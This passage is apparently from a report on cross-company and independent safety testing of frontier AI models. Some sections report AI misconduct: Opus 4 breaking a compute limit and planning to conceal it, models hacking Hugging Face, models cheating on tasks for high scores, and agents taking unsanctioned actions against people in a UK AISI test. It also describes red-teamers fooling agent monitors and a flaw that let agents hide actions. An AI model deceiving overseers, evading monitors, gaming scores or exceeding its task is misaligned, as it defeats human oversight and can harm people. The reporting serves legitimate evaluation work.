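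Unfamiliar testing software can distort results in subtler ways. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and in most tests it had OpenAI's models write tool commands as ordinary text instead of using the interface OpenAI provides. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. In SHADE-Arena, the software did use OpenAI's interface, but it discarded the models' private reasoning after each step, which could especially hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models succeeded at hidden sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to how well each model could work with the software at all. Software that makes a model worse at tasks in general also makes it worse at sabotage, so a dangerous model can look safe. Rival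 developers may be the most likely to make this mistake because they have the least practice with the model.

Using the same setup for both companies' models can also distort results. In another test, OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, then had simulated students try to persuade them to reveal it. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from the business using them. OpenAI left that layer out of the comparison because Claude has no equivalent, though a careful customer would use it. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, both better than under the common format.

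Even tests from one company can give different results. On Anthropic's main auditing tool, o3 scored as well as or better than Claude on most measures. A second tool, which ran an open-ended search for failures in 50 sessions per model, showed no such advantage. Claude was the judge in both. Hiding the models' names prevents simple favouritism, but Anthropic probably trained the judge towards the same idea of a good answer as the Claude models it was judging.

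Anthropic also had to skip every test that requires reading a model's private reasoning. But OpenAI could quote Opus 4's reasoning in its report, including a passage in which the model had broken a limit on computing power and was planning how to explain itself without admitting it. Private reasoning can reveal intentions that the final answer hides. It is also what a distiller most wants to copy, so a company has a commercial reason to withhold the material that would make a rival's safety test most informative.

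Finally, each company chose which of its tests to run and which results to print, and the two exchanged results before publishing. Anthropic said it published no scores for deception and self-preservation because its auditing agent had often mishandled those scenarios. That is a good reason, but readers have to trust that it was the real one. In a future round, the companies could remove much of this doubt by publishing the list of tests before running them.

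### The contract of 2026

The pilot depended on goodwill. In August 2025, the month the results came out, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says Anthropic did so because OpenAI programmers had allegedly breached its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Unless a contract prevents it, a company can cut off a rival's safety testers in the same way.

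On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had worked on a deal to test each other's models. Under the terms summarised in AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would retain the other's data.

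The reports do not explain the retention clause. It could stop the tester from keeping the model's answers, which would make distillation harder. But a tester that has deleted its transcripts can't defend a disputed finding, and OpenAI caught its grader's mistakes in 2025 only by rereading transcripts. Perhaps the contract would have allowed short-term storage.

The clause could also stop the model's owner, a competitor, from storing the tester's questions. This matters more than it did in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a plan to keep data for 30 days on its most capable models, while OpenAI is offering a way to detect misuse without access to sensitive customer data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5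 because that would have exposed its private questions. If the clause covered questions, Anthropic would have had to exempt OpenAI from this retention. The exemption would have reduced security somewhat, because some attacks show up only across several conversations, and a safety tester's traffic looks much like an attacker's.

News outlets disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described ongoing negotiations. Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", a phrase taken from coverage summarised on a podcast.

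These accounts appear to come from the same article in The Information, whose headline refers to the deal in the past tense. *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the fullest summary, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, also says that the companies had negotiated "at one time" and that lawyers were finalising the agreement early in 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment.

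The companies almost certainly drafted a contract, and lawyers worked on it. The claim that talks were still under way in September seems to be a misreading, and the evidence that the deal had been abandoned is weak. Neither company has since announced a signed agreement.

It is also unclear how much the contract would have achieved, since OpenAI can already buy access to Claude, and Anthropic to GPT, like any other customer. A contract would give the testers formal permission and steadier access, and it might relax the filters as in 2025, although the reports do not mention this. Independent firms can do much of the same work on released models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a comparison by the startup Gray Swan of how often current models cheat on a task to get a high score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across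 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were also in the top seven. Gray Swan can't supply the companies' own unpublished tests, which would be the main benefit of a contract limited to models already on sale.

### Testing before release

Testing a model after its release can't delay that release. In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, suggested giving competitors a week or two of early access to each new model so they could test it before release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had flagged. Even the six members of the Frontier Model Forum do not share unreleased models with each other.

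Musk gave more detail at a conference in September. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) describes a scheme in which each company would open its API to rivals before launch. The rivals would run their own tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or deliberate deception, and would warn the public if the developer left a fault unfixed. Musk compared this to having someone else correct a book, because authors miss their own mistakes. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* lists the proposed participants as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies. Musk acknowledged that the scheme might not be perfect and said that rivals had not agreed to it. Chinese participation looks especially far off, because Ruberry (2026), in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*, reported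 that experts thought the US and Chinese leaders were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal when they met the following week.

The argument for early access is strong when a release is hard to undo, especially when a company lets anyone download the model. A week's warning could then prevent harm that a later fix could not. But the argument does not apply to every problem that can arise before release. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal testing. The draft contract would have excluded them, and a review just before launch might also have come too late.

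Another difficulty is that interpreting the results can take longer than running the tests. Each session of Anthropic's second auditing tool lasted about half an hour, but the companies finished testing in early July 2025 and did not publish until late August. A tester can send a private warning sooner than it can publish a report, but with only a week, it may have to choose between staying silent and raising an alarm based on a grader it has not checked.

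The number of reviews also grows quickly as more companies take part. If eight companies each release one model and all the others test it, they have to complete 56 reviews. Anthropic found a single exchange demanding. Assigning two or three reviewers to each release would cut the total to 16 or 24, and every model would still get outside testing.

Giving a competitor early access to a model can also hurt the developer's business. Two weeks' notice of a launch is enough time for the competitor to bring forward a product or cut a price. Ehsan points out that the reviewer would also learn the model's abilities, safeguards and weak points, which trade-secret law normally protects, and could collect its answers for distillation. Some of this would only happen two weeks early, because the same rival can buy access on launch day, but two weeks matter a lot when companies release models every month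 or so. If the developer cancels the launch, the rival will have learned about a product that never appears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also worried that cooperation between leading companies could break antitrust law.

Musk and Ehsan both expect a company that launches a model despite a rival's written warning to face a serious legal risk. Musk thinks this would make companies fix their models, but Ehsan thinks it would make them avoid the scheme, since a company that never invites a review never receives a warning that a court could later read. Ehsan's argument is more convincing while the scheme is voluntary, and it fits with none of Musk's rivals having signed up. Musk's argument would be much stronger if the law required every developer to take part, because none could then avoid the risk by staying out.

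A reviewer that competes with the developer has an incentive to exaggerate faults to delay a launch, but it may also be lenient because its own model is due for review soon. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. Reviewers could limit exaggeration by sharing the prompts and transcripts behind any warning so that others could repeat the test. This would not address leniency, because others would have no warning to check if the reviewer chose not to give one.

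Most of what a rival can offer is its tests, and it can share those without sending its staff. Anthropic could give a private test to an independent evaluator, which would run it on OpenAI's unreleased model and report only the safety findings. Anthropic would learn nothing about the launch, and OpenAI would not see the questions in advance. The evaluator would still have to adapt the test to the model, which caused problems in the 2025 pilot, but both companies could help. Some of the access this needs already exists. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of the non-profit METR access close to that of its own employees, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research examine some models before their release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

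## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Developers can show an independent evaluator things they would never show a rival, because the evaluator has no competing product. Until recently, though, they showed evaluators little besides the model. While preparing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions under a non-disclosure agreement, and the testers needed its approval to publish what they learned before the release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testing a model this way reveals much more about what it can do than about how the company trained it, how staff use it before release, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved.

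Embedded evaluators can look into those questions. They are outsiders with continuing access to a developer's systems and staff, close to what an employee has. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to bring them in. In October Anthropic gave desks to staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

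### Carrying methods between rivals

METR had already tried this kind of work at both companies. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a rogue AI agent and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's real agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models, which do their hard thinking in writing, would find it very difficult to do the same.

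From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one person to do much the same at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI benefited from a method METR had practised on its rival Anthropic, without METR having to tell it anything confidential about that company.

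METR's internal rules are designed to allow this. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Much of METR's staff can see its own methods, tasks and software, and it eventually publishes a lot of that work. Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted. When a company provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when everyone in the room knows which model it is. Only the researchers on that project can see the model's answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's analysis software. METR also warns staff against confirming that it does *not* have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

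The largest test of these rules so far was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that companies usually hide. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its secrets METR could disclose, METR wrote one public report. METR concluded that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A company could read its private report alongside the public one to get a rough idea of how it compared with the others.

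METR has also released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, as open-source software that other developers can use for free. Its users include at least one government unit.

Researchers can remember a training technique even if codenames are used. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, meaning their internal design, even from METR's embedded staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic, but it probably slows the spread of methods, because colleagues can't reuse a test if its details would reveal what the team saw.

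An evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) discloses two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, they got it from a server that a researcher had left reachable from the internet. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive either time, and it has since spent more on security. A successful attack could have exposed several companies at once, which is a risk of relying on one trusted intermediary.

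### What evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic gave METR the broader terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes how the six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

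CNA describes two lower tiers of access for Anthropic's other evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the virology test, is currently in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

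OpenAI gave each evaluator a separate subject and separate terms. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
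| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

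Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks, and it and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

The most unusual rule covers what Apollo hears in conversation. Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip as a finding. But the evaluator's best leads will often be about failures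 that left no good record, and those will be the hardest to confirm without OpenAI's help.

Critics objected that none of this was the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

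The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This seems a more serious gap than the lack of Slack access, because a company can let evaluators inspect a training run without disclosing that it decided to ignore its own staff's findings.

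### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its listed funders include foundations, individual donors and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the EU's AI Office. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so donors can evidently support a lot of work.

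METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth a great deal. In March, thieves used up $600,000 of credits that a developer had given it. Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally, but METR uses free credits for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If developers stopped providing them, METR would have to buy credits or do less work.

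Apollo Research, by contrast, argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and more established industries. OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to how favourable the results are, according to a summary of its general policy on outside testing by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. Coverage of the November agreements does not make clear what each of the four receives.

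Refusing payment from the company under examination removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, and an unpaid evaluator that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be gentle as a paid one. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would address both problems. Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an offer Zvi says the company turned down, and Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

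### Who controls the findings

Evaluators generally bring their own tests. OpenAI describes independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, and METR publishes or reuses much of what it develops. It is less clear who owns a test that an evaluator writes on a company's laptop using the company's private data. Coverage of the agreements discusses publication in detail but not ownership of these tests. Ownership affects sharing because a test that the evaluator can't take away helps only that company.

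Control over results is easier to judge because METR has already published several. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR more than they ideally should. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster.

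An outsider could not have said which of those reasons mattered more, but METR had seen the evidence. It could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version, which readers outside the company could not do. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with access to the unredacted text, and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they no longer have only the company's word that the cuts were reasonable.

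The OpenAI pilot was more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so. Both said they expected more transparency in future.

McCandlish said the November work was separate from the embedded team's, and METR's list of publications does not yet include a report attributed to the six staff. If Apollo started when OpenAI announced the programme, its four months end in March 2027. It is therefore too early to tell whether working inside a company produces better findings than METR's earlier visits did.

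METR can share its methods with governments more freely than its findings about particular companies. It advises the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and its president gave written testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate in September. But METR's rules limit staff to public information when they comment on developers. A staff member advising a regulator could explain how to test a monitor but normally couldn't reveal that a particular company's monitor had failed.

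### Whether a guest can criticise the host

All of this access depends on the company's goodwill. When METR and Redwood staff investigated the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what investigators examine. Zvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over information they shared in an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees hesitate to speak frankly to an evaluator.

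METR's record is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and wording, among other faults. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. But a complaint about a survey does the company little harm. A finding that could stop the launch of a major model would be a much harder test, and as far as is publicly known, METR has not had to make such a finding from inside a company.

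Ending outside review altogether would also be awkward for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which have signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations. But the agreement is voluntary, and a company could comply by replacing a tough evaluator with a lenient one.

### Too few people

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said six people with an employee's access will spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents.

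Evaluators already use AI for much of their reading. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack delegated heavily to AI agents, and one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Restrictions on sharing information between projects make the shortage worse. METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff. If each of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report wanted six people who worked on no other company's project, METR would have nobody left to develop new methods. Hiring will help, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also spreading the work among more evaluators. OpenAI has four, while Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and is in talks with Hugging Face. But with more evaluators, more people know the companies' secrets, and each evaluator is less likely to see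 the same flaw at two companies.

### When a warning can't leave the building

The flaws that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring could exist elsewhere, since other developers also use software to watch their agents. The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, so a rival with the same flaws might not recognise them. OpenAI could choose to send the details to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers flaws in safeguards, but developers outside the Forum would not receive them.

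The secrecy is reasonable at first, but it becomes harder to defend once OpenAI has patched its own systems. The details are then of little use against OpenAI and mainly useful to other companies that still have the flaw. METR can partly work around the secrecy by testing for the same kind of weakness at the next companies it works with, if its contracts and internal information barriers allow the researcher to do so. METR's public accounts of its tests at Anthropic and OpenAI also help a little by showing other developers that such monitors can be fooled, although they name the company concerned. A better contract would let evaluators warn other developers about a type of flaw after a fixed period, without naming the company where they found it.

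### The FTC asks for documents and testimony

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also sought marketing materials and planned to take testimony from top executives at both companies.

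CBS News wrote that subpoenas to third-party organisations would follow, and Engadget described the later recipients as third-party AI companies. Neither named METR, so the claim that the FTC included it is unconfirmed. METR would be an obvious candidate because it has worked inside both companies.

A private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from a valid legal demand. At most, an evaluator can promise to keep a company's information secret unless the law requires disclosure, and to warn the company first where the law allows. US law restricts what the FTC can publish from an investigation, so one developer would not learn another's secrets through a subpoena. But the agency can share material with Congress and other law enforcement bodies, and evidence can become public if a case reaches court.

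Regulators could obtain many of the same documents without an evaluator present. The FTC, for example, could demand the 61-page report directly from OpenAI. But an evaluator also has its own notes and remembers what employees said. If an engineer mentions a disabled monitor over lunch, the evaluator may become a witness, so a cautious company lawyer would approve contacts in advance and keep conversations formal. Critics dislike these restrictions at OpenAI. Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged documents also makes legal sense, because showing them to outsiders can forfeit the privilege.

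METR's internal information barriers would limit what each researcher could disclose, since one who worked only at Anthropic has nothing to reveal about OpenAI. Keeping fewer records would limit disclosure further, and in the OpenAI pilot the researchers' devices never left the premises. However, researchers could still be asked to testify about what they remember.

Complete immunity for evaluators would be a mistake, because an evaluator may hold the best evidence that a company misled customers about its safeguards. A narrower rule could protect an evaluator's notes of staff interviews but still let the FTC obtain the company's own records and question its employees. Engineers could then speak more freely to evaluators.

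## Government testing institutes and their joint tests

CAISI in the US and UK AISI, the best-known government testers of frontier models, can't demand documents from a developer as the FTC can. They depend on voluntary agreements, so each has to give developers a reason to cooperate. One incentive is access to expertise that private evaluators rarely have. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing in classified environments and a taskforce of national security specialists from across the US government who comment on the evaluations.

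### What each side provides

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 it became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, after President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities.

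| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere |
| What they provide | Models before release, often with safeguards weakened or removed | Models before release, with the option of switching off misuse filters |
| What they get back | Reports of flaws, suggested safety improvements, joint research | Reports of flaws, joint research and publications |
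| Institute's annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |

Some of the agreements go beyond testing. AISI says its partnership with Google DeepMind includes shared data and joint papers on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreements with both institutes largely as joint work on better test methods. NIST does not say whether developers must also hand over the results of their own tests.

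The public learns more from AISI than from CAISI. AISI has published a report on trends across more than 30 frontier systems. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It later stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*, which carries an Associated Press report, adds that the centre has no permanent head and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

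The assessments CAISI published in 2026 included those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all from Chinese developers that release their models openly. CAISI had no confidential relationship with those companies to protect. The rules for testing American models are less public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

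Voluntary access to models can easily stop, as Britain found in September. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold models from British testers until a US review was complete, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

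In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. By November the institute also had an unreleased OpenAI model. The interruption was short, at least for OpenAI, but it showed that AISI's access can be interrupted at the request of a developer's own government, which no contract between AISI and the developer could prevent.

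### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented exchange between an institute and a developer took place in July 2025 and concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI received early access, used it to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

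CAISI's team found two previously unknown flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that person had logged in. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later built a demonstration that got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI resolved the problem and published an outline in September.

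CAISI first concluded that the two bugs were harmless. If it had reported them that way, OpenAI might reasonably have left them for later. The testers found the danger because their team included specialists in both ordinary cybersecurity and AI agents. Early access gave them more time to understand the system than testers who first see a product at launch, but it did not prevent the problem on its own, since the flaws were in a product that people were already using.

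A developer could also turn an institute's discovery into a permanent test. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the model against jailbreaks that company staff and outsiders had found in earlier testing, but does not identify which, if any, came from CAISI or AISI. Other companies that build agents got only the outline, which is enough to warn them about the type of problem but not to let them rerun CAISI's test.

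### Free software, private networks

AISI's most widely shared product is Inspect, a program for running evaluations, released publicly in 2024. Inspect splits a test into three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, with correct answers or conditions for success. A solver puts each task to the model and can give it tools, a particular prompt or several attempts. A scorer marks the result. Another tester can change only the solver and measure how much of a score came from better elicitation. In 2026 AISI also released optstop, which saves computing time by continuing a test only where the result is not yet precise enough.

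AISI builds the difficult tasks itself, including its cyber ranges, since neither tool supplies them. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both. AISI publishes results and technical reports from its ranges, but it has not announced a way for other testers to use its Zero Energy range. Keeping that range private stops developers from training on it.

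Testers can also let others get a model's score on a test without giving them the questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps private. CAISI and the company Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale withheld the questions so that models could not have seen them before.

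Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem and published the general findings. The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models without the 600 questions.

### What Zero Energy revealed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

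The models had no published solution to memorise, so they had to work out their own. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced that behaviour.

It is less certain how well these results apply to real networks. The simulated company was small, had no human defenders and used security updates from before September 2026. It also kept everything on its own premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services. Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for the models' skill, but the results don't show how likely a real attack is to succeed against staff who are watching for one.

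Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own. Within a day of publication, the evaluation led the NCSC to advise organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The evaluation's effect on OpenAI is unknown, and the company did not comment. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", and GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the report came out.

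The range also became outdated very quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models, and a pass or fail will still be informative for those. But both Astra models passed every completed run, so their results now differ only in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, each over two and a half times the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

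### Mistakes worth publishing

The router error, which AISI's review missed, gave the models a head start, so the test can't show whether they would have got in from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage. If so, its failure is still good evidence that the Astra models are much better hackers. Mathur reports that in the next version AISI will test models starting outside the network as well as inside it.

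The July 2026 accident, in which agents with internet access acted against real people, had a similar mix of causes. AISI was using seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that in some runs a badly configured prompt had made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's scope. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Staff also hadn't told the agents not to manipulate people, which hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

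AISI released some of those prompts, so outsiders could check its account. OpenAI and Anthropic had not done this when they disclosed their own accidents. In Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the AI had gone beyond its assignment but pointed out that it "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". Other evaluators can add the missing prohibitions and see whether models obey them.

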